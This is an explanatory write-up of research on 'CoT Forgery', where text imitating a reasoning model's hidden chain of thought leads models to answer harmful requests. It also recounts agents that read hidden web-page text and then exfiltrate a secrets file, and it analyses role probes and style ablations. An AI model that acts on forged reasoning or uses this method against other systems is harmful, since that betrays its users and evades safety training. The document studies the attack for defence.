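# CoT Forgery: why reasoning models trusted forged reasoning as their own

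## How a reasoning model tells its own thoughts from other text

CoT Forgery is an attack on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Most chat products hide this reasoning from the user by default. The attacker writes a passage that imitates it and puts the passage in a message or a web page. When the attack works, the model acts on the passage as if it had reached the conclusion itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduced the attack and reported a success rate of about 60% against models that almost never complied with the same requests without it.

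A reasoning model can mistake someone else's text for its own thoughts, though a person would be unlikely to do so with a stranger's note. The reason lies in what the model receives as input.

### One string of text

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A chat window shows a conversation as separate turns, but the model receives it as a single string. Before each reply, software builds this string by joining the provider's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the model has fetched, and the model's earlier answers and reasoning.

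The string is the model's only record of the conversation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an extended write-up of their paper, point out that anyone who edits the string changes the model's record of its own past. If someone deletes a turn, the model has no record that the exchange took place. If someone rewrites one of the model's earlier answers, it continues from the rewritten version. People can more easily tell their own thoughts from other people's speech, because they hear speech through their ears but not their thoughts. A model receives its own reasoning and a stranger's web page by the same route and in the same form.

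OpenAI's documentation for harmony, the text format of its downloadable gpt-oss models, gives an example in which a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The user would see only the question and the reply, but the model receives a much longer string. It begins with a system message, which consists of a special start marker, the word "system", text that identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the date and sets the reasoning effort to high, and an end marker. The next message is from the developer, meaning whoever built the application. It contains an instruction to answer in riddles and a list of two functions that the model may call, one for the user's location and one for the current weather. The user's question follows as a single line between its own markers. The string ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there, with separately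 labelled channels for its chain of thought, its function calls and the reply. If it calls the weather function, the application adds the result to the string as another message and runs the model again on the whole string.

### Roles and privilege

The markers in that example are role tags. A role is the labelled source of a stretch of text, and a role tag is the set of special tokens that mark where that text begins and ends.

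According to Ye and colleagues, nobody planned the system of tags. Around 2020, GPT-3 might respond to a bare question with another question, because it only continued the user's text. Users found that writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it produced an answer, because the training data included plenty of written dialogue. ChatGPT turned these typed labels into tags in 2022, and software now inserts them where users cannot edit them. Tool tags came later, at first for the results of simple function calls, and reasoning tags gave reasoning models a private scratchpad.

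Ye and colleagues work with five roles:

| Role | Source of the text | What the tag should signal to the model |
|---|---|---|
| System | The provider or the application's builder | General rules for the whole conversation |
| User | The person making the request | A request from outside, possibly hostile, that needs a response |
| Reasoning | The model, before its visible answer | Its own reasoning, to trust and act on |
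| Assistant | The model's visible answers | Its own output, to continue from |
| Tool | Web pages, files, the results of programs | Outside data to use but never to obey |

Formats differ in detail. In harmony, for instance, the chain of thought is a channel inside the assistant's messages rather than a top-level role.

Each role also has a privilege, which is how much authority its text should have over the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. It proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the purpose set by higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car-sales bot, the bot should speak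 Spanish when the user asks it to, but it should not sell the user a car for a dollar.

OpenAI has since added the developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule exactly. Number the roles from 1 to 4: system, developer, user, tool. Write $R_0$ for everything the model could possibly reply, $A_k$ for the replies that obey role $k$, and $R_k$ for the replies still open to the model once it has taken role $k$ into account. Then

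$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k \quad \text{if the two sets overlap, and} \quad R_k = R_{k-1} \quad \text{if they do not.}$$

Each role may narrow the set of acceptable responses, but if a role's instructions would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores them. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer sets up a maths tutor that must help without giving away the answer, and a user asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation. No response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's instruction and offers a first step towards factoring the equation.

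Taken literally, this rule would have the model follow any instruction on a web page that doesn't conflict with what the developer or the user has said. If a page asked the model to add a link to its summary, for example, the model would add it unless the developer or the user had said something to the contrary. Other versions of the hierarchy are stricter. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions that it finds while browsing or using tools. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), gives tool messages no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Researchers also haven't agreed on the number of levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct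 Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five.

The chain of thought has no clear place in these rankings. Wallace and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not a reasoning model, and put everything a model writes into one category below the user. Guo and colleagues leave the model's own text out of their ranking. OpenAI puts assistant messages on the lowest level, beside tool output, yet describes the hidden chain of thought as guiding the model's behaviour. These positions need not conflict, since the hierarchy ranks instructions and a chain of thought mostly supplies conclusions. In practice, though, text that guides a model's behaviour has considerable influence whatever its official rank, so Ye and colleagues treat reasoning as more privileged than anything the user writes.

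Models learn the hierarchy in training. To teach a model to follow instructions that fit together, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions were hostile, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately kept out of the training data. The training also made the model refuse some additional harmless requests that resembled attacks.

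Ordinary data has the same effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that recent training corpora contain many logged conversations in which the model does what the system message asks, so a model picks up the habit even from text that nobody designed to teach it. The paper concludes that security requires correct labels, because training has already disposed the model to give more influence to text inside a privileged tag.

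### Why attackers imitate

An attacker might therefore try to type a privileged tag. On a hosted service this normally fails, because the provider's software adds the real tags, which contain special tokens that ordinary typing does not produce. If a user types the same characters, the software can split them into ordinary text, such as a bracket, a word and another bracket.

There are exceptions. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls the entire string. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, as the Model Spec states. Some applications may filter their inputs badly; *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack called ChatInject, which puts forged role templates into tool output. But where the filtering works, an attacker can't change the role label and can only write text that sounds as if it came from a more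 trusted role.

### Prompt injection

Ye and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack in which low-privilege text gains the authority of a more privileged role. Its two main forms have different victims.

In a chat jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The user wants something the provider forbids, and writes a message that imitates a system instruction or includes invented earlier replies in which the model seems to have already agreed. When an agent is hijacked, the user is usually the victim. An agent is a model that uses tools to do things like read web pages, run programs and send email. A third party hides an instruction in something the agent will read, phrased as if the user had written it. Wallace and colleagues imagine an email assistant whose user asks it to read out the latest message. The message contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and the assistant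 obeys. The user has done nothing unusual and may notice nothing. The hidden instruction is also hard to spot, because it may be only a few tokens in an enormous web page.

Researchers use the term "prompt injection" differently. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the text comes from the user and indirect when it comes from a third party, and they use "jailbreak" for any attempt to escape a model's safety training. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role, so a user who gets a forbidden answer by patient persuasion has jailbroken the model without prompt injection.

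Researchers usually measure all these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. What counts as success depends on the test. When Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent with access to a file of secrets, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server.

An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. Frontier models of late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard injection benchmarks, but Ye and colleagues cite work in which human red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, succeeded nearly every time. People can rephrase an attack until it works, while a benchmark uses a fixed list. Ye and colleagues also cite a May 2026 test in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4, and they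 expect skilled people would do better.

### Perceiving the role or recognising the attack

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that a model might have learned from its training against injections, which may explain why the same model does so well on a list of attacks and so badly against a human attacker. Suppose an agent fetches a web page with a hidden request for a file of passwords. A model with role perception represents the page as tool output, which has no authority to give orders, so the request fails however the attacker words it. A model that relies on attack memorisation refuses because the request looks like the many requests for password files it met in training.

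A model that has memorised attack patterns and a model that recognises the source of a text both pass a test made of familiar attacks, but they respond differently to new ones. Memorised patterns cover only attacks that resemble the training examples, and an attacker who can rephrase freely can usually avoid those. Rephrasing a text doesn't change its source, so a defence that depends on the source should also work against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

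Wang and colleagues noticed that the usual tests cannot show whether a model is responding to a text's role or to its hostile content, because hostile text appears only in the user role in both training and evaluation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built with the method of Wallace and colleagues, and tested it before and after. In each test, the system message gave a bot some restriction, such as a financial bot that must decline to recommend particular investments, and the user asked for what the bot had to decline. A sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions appeared either in the user's message or in the system message, which has the authority to lift its own restrictions. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of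 the time, so the sentence's location made almost no difference.

The gap shrank from 26 percentage points to less than one, which is hard to reconcile with training that teaches roles. People could disagree about the right answer when a system message makes a rule and then cancels it, but the gap shrank whichever answer is right.

To rule out memorisation, Wang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 2,300 harmless examples and only then tested it on attacks. The model improved, but partly by relying on cues that merely accompanied the role. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed, because it still followed whichever instruction looked like its training tasks. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one collection of hijacking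 attempts from 33% to 72%. The model also apparently relied on position, treating only the text nearest the beginning as privileged. In a password-checking test, placing a little harmless text before the key instruction cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. The researchers suspect that role tags are a weak signal because they are rare in the text on which models first train, so a model falls back on other cues that accompany the role.

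Hierarchy training has done better in more recent results. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept inventing new attacks, and its robustness against adaptive human red-teamers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model can't have relied on a list of known phrases, since its training carried over this well to unfamiliar attackers. The training also included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, which the model had to grant, so it was penalised for refusing whatever mentions a password. But here too, the training attacks appeared only in lower-ranking roles. The gain could come from better role perception or from a much broader sense of what attacks look like. Guo and colleagues did not try to separate these by moving the same sentence from one role to another.

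Ye and colleagues point out that even that experiment has a limit. If a model's output stays the same when text changes roles, the model may have misidentified the role, or it may have identified the role correctly and then disregarded the hierarchy. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to tell which happened.

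## What was disclosed and how often the attack worked

Ye and colleagues developed CoT Forgery for a public contest that OpenAI ran in 2025 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants looked for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable reasoning models. Ye and colleagues say they won. Their write-up dates the work to late 2025, but an MIT Technology Review article of July 2026, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, puts the win in August 2025. August may have been the deadline for entries, with the result coming later.

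OpenAI seems to have found the same weakness independently. According to MIT Technology Review, its researchers say that GPT-Red, a language model they use to search for weaknesses in other models, found a very similar method at about the same time. They call the method a fake chain of thought. If they are right, the idea was not especially hard to find, since an automated search found it on its own.

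### From contest entry to press story

Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui are independent researchers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their paper circulated as a preprint some months before formal publication, and one version is dated 16 March 2026. They last updated the extended write-up in June.

The paper was formally published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Tom's Hardware's *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe* (2026) gave the date as 6 July, but that was the opening day, which the organisers set aside for tutorials and exhibitors. ICML's website lists workshops for 10 and 11 July and the main conference for 7 to 9 July, when a paper in the main programme would have been presented.

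Press coverage began before the conference did. The Tom's Hardware report appeared on 1 July and led with the oddest forgery, in which the invented reasoning permits a drug recipe because the user is wearing a green shirt. A day later, Papp (2026) described the suspected cause in *Chain-of-Thought Spoofing Targets Reasoning AI Models*, on the electronics site Hackaday, as models giving more weight to writing style than to role tags. The longer MIT Technology Review article came out later in July and had reached a wide audience by 30 July, when Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* reprinted parts of it for discussion.

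Some of this coverage went further than the research. The MIT Technology Review article opens by attributing to the researchers the view that nobody can make language models fully secure, but it quotes Ye as saying that there is "a real probability" of the problem being unsolvable. The paper leaves the question more open. One of the unanswered questions Ye and colleagues list is how model design and training could cleanly separate roles, so they probably don't think they have shown this to be impossible. The article also reports that Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, liked the paper but noted that leading models had become much harder to attack in this way.

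### What the attacker does

The forged passage concludes that the rules allow a request the model would otherwise refuse. The attacker can put the request and the passage in a single message or web page. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and doesn't revise the text after a refusal.

In the experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one forgery for each harmful request, and the researchers sent it unedited. CoT Forgery therefore had one attempt at each request, whereas human red-teamers can rephrase until something works. An attacker who could retry would presumably succeed more often. However, the researchers had already developed the general method for a contest, so the success rates are for a finished attack and don't reflect the effort of finding it.

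Kuo, Zhang and colleagues had already used planted mock reasoning against OpenAI's o1 and o3 and other reasoning models in *H-CoT* (2025). Ye and colleagues added a specific use for it, designing their forgeries to test whether a model can tell its own reasoning from someone else's text. They compared the results with measurements of the model's internal activations.

### Harmful requests in chat

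The first experiment used StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests that Souly, Lu and colleagues published in 2024. Ye and colleagues sent these requests to six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and the three sizes of GPT-5 (nano, mini and full). Each model received every request both on its own and with forged reasoning, under the same settings.

The six models were chosen because they did very well on standard safety tests and were known to reason about safety before answering. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models and o4-mini by deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The GPT-5 models had further protections, including a rule-based check on their reasoning. Good scores on ordinary tests make a failure more striking, but a model that habitually reasons about its policies in its chain of thought may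 also be unusually vulnerable to invented reasoning about policy. Results from these six models alone would therefore be weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

The researchers tested two versions of each of 313 requests on six models, which produced 3,756 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each final answer against the original request. It classified the answer as supplying the requested information, refusing or ignoring the request, or redirecting to something harmless on the same subject, such as describing a drug's dangers in response to a question about making it. Only answers that supplied the information counted as successes for the attacker. A test that looked only for refusals would have counted redirections as successes too, making the attack look more effective than it was.

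It was sensible to leave the forged passage out of the judge's input, because the judge is also a language model and the passage might have affected its verdict. The grading still has two weaknesses. None of the three verdicts depends on whether the information is correct, so a confidently worded but useless recipe would still count as a success. The same model also wrote the forgeries and graded the results. Ye and colleagues partly address the second weakness by reporting similar success rates when they used comparable models, such as GLM-4.7, instead of Gemini.

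Without forged reasoning, the six models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests. With it, o4-mini and both gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models complied with 17 to 52%. With 313 requests, chance could shift any one rate by roughly five percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the effect of the forgery or the difference between the two groups of models.

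The write-up also says that the attack works just as well for extreme requests, whereas most jailbreaks work less well as requests become more extreme. The results for the weaker group are partly consistent with this claim, because a model that complies with more than four-fifths of a varied list of harmful requests can't be refusing many of the most extreme ones.

Ye and colleagues also compare CoT Forgery with standard jailbreaks, which had success rates in the same 0 to 4% range. This comparison is weaker than the one with bare requests because the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's published reports on its models, so the attacks were not tested under the same conditions. The results show that the forgeries succeeded against models OpenAI had found to be robust, but not exactly how many times more often they succeeded than standard jailbreaks.

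The researchers measured these success rates on the models directly, so the rates may not hold for consumer chat products, which normally add a system message and may filter what goes in and comes out. They ran the gpt-oss models on their own machines with the standard system message, and checked that hosted copies gave comparable results. They reached the other models through OpenAI's API and sent no system message. All the models used their maximum reasoning effort.

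On some requests, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 nano kept reasoning without ever reaching an answer. The researchers got around this by putting a harmless, unrelated question before the request. They report that this made no meaningful difference to the success rate among completed answers.

### A web page that hijacks an agent

Several Slashdot readers objected that anyone can find drug recipes and similar material with a search engine or in a library. This objection is partly valid for the chat experiment, where the harm lies entirely in the information, but it doesn't apply to the second experiment, where the model could act on a computer and the victim was its own user.

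Here Ye and colleagues set up each model as an agent whose only tool was a command shell for running programs. Its workspace contained the kind of file where developers keep passwords and access keys. The user asked for a short summary of a web page. The agent reasoned about what to do, ran a command, read the output, and repeated these steps until it had no more commands to run.

The researchers took 100 Wikipedia pages and made two versions of each. The first version contained an ordinary prompt injection, a fake user order to find the secret file and send it to an outside server. The second contained the same order followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified sending the file. In both versions, the added text was invisible to anyone viewing the page in a browser.

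The paper includes the record of one successful attack. The user had warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands that might be in the page. After reading the page, the agent first noted in its reasoning that it was not allowed to upload secrets, but then it adopted the forged justification and sent the file anyway.

The paper's main text requires a completed upload for an attack to count as successful, but according to the appendix, the judge counted any attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the complete record of each run, including the model's reasoning or, where the model reveals only a summary, that summary. The rates therefore measure how often the model complied, and fewer files may have left the machine. For example, an agent might obey the attacker but fail to leak the file because the company's network blocks unknown servers.

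Grading was easier here than in the chat experiment because the judge only had to check whether the record contained a command to send a file. In several tests, the researchers replaced Gemini as the judge with other frontier models, which agreed with Gemini on all 200 samples.

The ordinary injections mostly failed. Five of the models tried to send the file in 0 to 2% of runs, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Forged reasoning raised every model's rate to between 56 and 70%. Each rate is based on only 100 pages, so chance could move it by about ten points in either direction, and the ranking of the models between 56 and 70% means little.

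The GPT-5 models were clearly more resistant than the others in chat but not as agents, so their additional protections apparently didn't carry over to this task. One possible reason is that agents ordinarily upload files, so a false justification for doing so doesn't need to be as convincing as one for providing a drug recipe. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

Neither experiment alone can show why the forgeries work. Both compare a bare request or order with the same text plus a forged passage, which adds an argument for complying and puts it in the style of the model's own reasoning. The argument might have persuaded some of the models even in a different style. Separating the two effects requires keeping the argument and changing the style.

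### Models from other developers

Ye and colleagues focused on OpenAI's models so that they could compare them using the same benchmarks and reasoning settings. They also tried the attack on three models from Chinese developers to see whether the weakness was limited to OpenAI's models. It succeeded 92% of the time against GLM-4.6, 84% against Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% against MiniMax-M2.

The researchers did not change the attack for these models, which is a little surprising because the method depends on imitating a particular model's reasoning. They partly explain this elsewhere in the appendix, noting that several families of models have come to reason in a similar style, so one set of examples could work for most of them.

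These results make it unlikely that the weakness comes from something specific to OpenAI, but they are less detailed than the main experiments. They are described in a single short paragraph, which gives no baselines. If one of the three models already answered many of the requests without the forgery, then the forgery explains less of that model's score. The paragraph also doesn't identify the test, though the StrongREJECT requests are the most likely candidate.

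Cui and Ye told MIT Technology Review that they have since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article gives no model names or success rates. The report is useful for deciding what to investigate next, but it is weaker evidence than the published experiments.

### What the 60% averages over

The 60% in Ye and colleagues' abstract is the average across the six OpenAI models in the chat experiment. Tom's Hardware reported this as roughly 60% "across every model tested", which a reader could easily take to mean that each model complied about 60% of the time.

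The 60% average falls in a gap between two groups, with three models above 80% and the other three at 52% or below. For the six to average 60%, the three more vulnerable models must have complied with between 80 and 91% of the requests. The average would have badly misled someone who wanted to know the risk for a particular model in 2025, because it understated the risk for gpt-oss-120b and overstated it for the most resistant GPT-5 model.

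The average also depends on which models the researchers chose. Adding the three Chinese models would raise it to about 68%, if they took the same test. Leaving out the GPT-5 family would raise it much further. The 60% is best read as a summary of one set of experiments, because the six models are not a fair sample of any natural population of models.

The average for the agent experiment was 61%, close enough to the other average that the two are easy to confuse. The agent average summarizes its data better, because every model was within nine percentage points of it.

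Small differences between the paper's figures are probably harmless. For instance, ordinary forgeries succeeded an average of 61% and 63% of the time in two follow-up experiments on the chat requests. A larger discrepancy concerns gpt-oss-20b. In a test that altered individual features of the wording, Ye and colleagues report a 61% success rate for unaltered forgeries against this model alone, but the main experiment puts the rate above 80%. They don't explain the difference, which may come from a different sample of requests or from using the all-model average as the starting point. The exact rate for gpt-oss-20b is therefore less certain than the main result suggests, but it is clearly far above the baseline of at most 4%.

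All nine models with published success rates date from 2025. The researchers acknowledge this and say in their write-up that the leading closed models of mid-2026 mostly resist the attack.

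## How writing style passes for the model's own reasoning

To separate the effect of a forgery's style from that of its argument, Ye and colleagues kept each argument and changed its wording.

### The same argument in ordinary prose

In a test the researchers call destyling, a second language model rewrote each forged passage in ordinary prose, keeping the content but removing the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The harmful request stayed the same. The attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a similar fall in every model. A model convinced by the argument should have complied with the rewritten version too, since it gave the same reasons for the same conclusion.

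OpenAI's reasoning models had an unusually recognisable style in 2025. Ye and colleagues describe terse sentences, a characteristic vocabulary and a great deal of discussion of safety, probably as a result of deliberative alignment. Such a style is easy to imitate and to remove. Destyling a forgery would presumably have less effect on a model whose reasoning already reads like ordinary prose, because the rewritten forgery would still resemble that reasoning.

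The remaining 10% is slightly higher than the 0 to 4% for bare requests, perhaps because the argument has some effect of its own or because the rewriting left traces of the style. An ordinary forgery still needs the argument, because text that sounded like reasoning but didn't conclude in favour of the request would give the model no conclusion to act on. The style seems to determine how much weight the model gives that conclusion.

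A finer test altered the forgeries' pronouns, word choice and syntax, first separately and then together. Altering pronouns lowered the success rate only from 61% to 58%, a change that chance alone could produce if the researchers used all 313 requests. This small effect is surprising, since first-person wording might seem the clearest sign that a thought is one's own. Altering word choice lowered the rate to 42%, and altering syntax had the largest single effect, lowering it to 26%. Altering all three lowered it to 10%. The separate reductions add up to 57 points, close to the 51 points for the combined change, so the features seem to contribute more or less independently.

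The paper's table labels this breakdown as gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% starting rate conflicts with the main result for that model. The most likely explanation is a wrong label, because the table's starting and ending figures exactly match those the main text gives for the models as a group, and a single model would match both only by coincidence. A wrong label would change which models the breakdown describes, but not the order of the features.

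Rewriting a whole passage could also lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to style. For example, the second model might make the argument vaguer or describe the harmful purpose more openly. Ye accepted part of this point in a reply to Owain Mogford, writing that destyling changes a lot at once, which makes other explanations harder to rule out. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, had repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction.

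Narrower edits are less open to this objection. Ye and colleagues report that replacing a single two-word phrase common in the models' reasoning lowered success by 19%. Such a small change seems unlikely to ruin an argument. The figure matches the 19-point drop for word choice, so that test may have consisted of little more than this substitution.

Wording clearly matters, but as in the tests that moved text between roles, success rates can't show whether the model mistook the passage for its own reasoning. Destyling would ruin the attack even if the model correctly identified the passage as the user's and simply gave extra weight to that style. The researchers therefore needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text before it responds.

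### Training a probe on identical text

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. Each of the model's layers updates these numbers using information from earlier tokens. The activations of a word in the middle of a message can therefore contain information about the tag that opened the message, hundreds of tokens earlier. A role probe is a simple classifier that uses one token's activations to estimate which role's tags surround it.

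Training such a classifier on real conversations would have spoiled the experiment, even though every token in them already has a known role. Text inside user tags usually asks for something, and text inside reasoning tags sounds like analysis, so tag and style always agree. The classifier could score perfectly by learning what analysis sounds like, without learning anything about tags. It would then give forged reasoning a high score too, but only because the forgery was written in the style of reasoning.

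Ye and colleagues instead used ordinary web text from C4 and Dolma3, two large datasets for training language models. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. Because the words were the same, a probe could not tell the copies apart by content or style. In their example, a notice for a beginners' barbecue class, any difference between copies in the activations of the word "class" had to come from the tags. For each model, 250 passages of 1,024 tokens gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens.

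In many models, the chain of thought comes before the visible answer in the assistant's message, so a passage in the assistant role must follow a completed block of reasoning and appears further along in the string. A probe could therefore learn to measure the distance from the start, or from the reasoning tag, instead of the role. To prevent this, the researchers filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length, excluded that filler from the training data, and put matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles. They also excluded the activations of the tags themselves, so that the probe had to learn how a tag affects the text inside it.

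The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for choosing among several categories. It has one list of weights $w_r$ and one constant $b_r$ for each role $r$. Given the activations $h_t$ of a token $t$, it multiplies the activations by the weights for each role, adds them up, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)}.$$

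The CoTness of a token is the probability for the reasoning role:

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t).$$

A CoTness of 85% means that the probe, given only a token's activations, estimates an 85% chance that the token is inside reasoning tags. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the user, tool, assistant and system roles. A passage's score is the average over its tokens.

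The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer they examined. Their main results come from a middle layer, because earlier work suggests that a model's representation of meaning is usually clearest there. They chose linear probes because a more powerful classifier might infer the role from scattered clues, whereas a linear one can only pick up information that the model already represents fairly directly.

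### A conversation about tomatoes

The first test on real dialogue used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b. A beginner asks how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. The model reasons briefly before each answer. The researchers ran the same words through the model with three different arrangements of tags.

With the correct tags, the chain of thought averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the visible answers 5%. The probe's training data included no conversations, yet the probe identified the reasoning almost perfectly. This result is the easiest to explain because the tags and the style both indicated the same role.

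The researchers then removed every tag from the conversation. The text that had been the chain of thought still averaged 83% on the probe, even though the probe was trained only on the effects of tags. Something else about the text, most likely its style, had nearly the same effect on the activations as a reasoning tag.

In the third arrangement, they put the entire conversation inside user tags, as if someone had pasted it into a single message. Every word now officially came from the user. The reasoning-style text averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The other kinds of text also kept their original roles, as the average scores show:

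| Kind of text, and the score for its original role | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (CoTness) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages (Userness) | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Visible answers (Assistantness) | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The tags made little difference to any of these scores. Even the user's messages scored about the same with their correct tags as with none. If the model relied mainly on tags to identify who was speaking, removing them should have lowered every score.

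The user tag in the third arrangement was probably not too far away to affect text near the end of a long message. The probe's training passages also ran to about a thousand tokens, and the probe had to recognise the role throughout, so it learned to detect a tag's effect even far from the tag.

A single conversation is only an illustration. Its tokens are not independent evidence, since a paragraph of reasoning is likely to score high or low as a whole. The conversation also contained genuine reasoning rather than an attacker's imitation, though actual forgeries score at least as high as the model's own reasoning.

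### User-style text in tool output

To test the result on a larger scale, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. They tested four downloadable models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They kept the human messages but had each model write new answers, because a low score on answers written by someone else might have reflected only an unfamiliar style.

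This time the conflicting arrangement put everything in tool tags, so that the user-style text resembled an ordinary injection against an agent. If tags determined the role, Userness should have dropped to nearly zero and Toolness should have risen to nearly 100%. These are the average scores for the user-style text:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in user tags | Toolness in tool tags |
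|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

In all four models, user-style text still scored 76 to 88% Userness inside tool tags. The models' own answers scored even higher for their original role, with 85 to 98% Assistantness inside the same tags.

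The paper goes too far in describing the tag as ignored. Every model's Toolness rose when the tag changed, reaching nearly 20% in two of them. The effect looks larger in terms of odds, because percentages near the top of the scale have little room to move. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average scores favour the user role over the tool role by about 20 to 1 with the correct tag and about 4 to 1 with the wrong one. The wrong tag cut the odds by a factor of about five, but they still favoured the user role. The paper's description of tags as weak offsets to style fits these numbers better. It also fits the finding that untagged text often scored between correctly and incorrectly tagged text. Tag and style seem to affect the same measurement, with style having the larger effect.

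If the models had lost all information about tags, fixing the problem might require developers to redesign how models receive roles. If the information is present but weak, training might strengthen it.

The researchers also repeated the measurement at different depths and report that style outweighed the tags from the early layers onwards. In Mogford's replication, the score for reasoning-style text was about 87% at layer 8 but about 67% at layer 12, which Mogford takes to be the layer used in the paper. Even the lower score is well above what correct role perception would produce. But the gap suggests that the exact score depends on the layer, so a percentage from a single layer is less precise than it might seem.

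A more serious limit is that the four-model test did not cover reasoning. The paper reports chance accuracy of about 33% for this test, so the probes must have chosen among three roles, evidently user, assistant and tool. Ye and colleagues explain in the write-up that the method needs roles a linear classifier can separate. Every model they tried clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b was especially good at separating all the roles.

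The internal evidence that reasoning-style text passes for reasoning comes mainly from gpt-oss-20b. There is none for o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, because outside researchers can reach them only through an API and can't read their activations. Their behaviour gives reasonable but indirect support for the claim that the same thing happens in them, mainly because destyling weakened the attack in every model.

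### What a high score means

A probe's probabilities must sum to 1 over a fixed set of roles, so they cannot show that a text fits none of them. A high probability doesn't rule this out, because a logistic regression tends to give more extreme probabilities the further a case lies from the boundary between categories, even if the case is nothing like its training data. The researchers trained the probes on web pages and applied them to chains of thought, so a CoTness of 85% could in principle mean only that the text was unusual and that reasoning was the nearest category.

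Ye and colleagues anticipated this problem and accepted a probe only if it could identify both the tags around web text that was not in its training data and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second check matters more here. Arbitrary scores for conversational text would be unlikely to match the correct roles in the gardening conversation, and again for user and assistant text in four models.

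Passing the check shows that the probe has learned something about roles that carries over from web text to dialogue, but not what the model uses to infer those roles. In a correctly tagged conversation, the tag and the style indicate the same role, so a probe would pass whether it was responding to the effect of the tag, the effect of the style or both.

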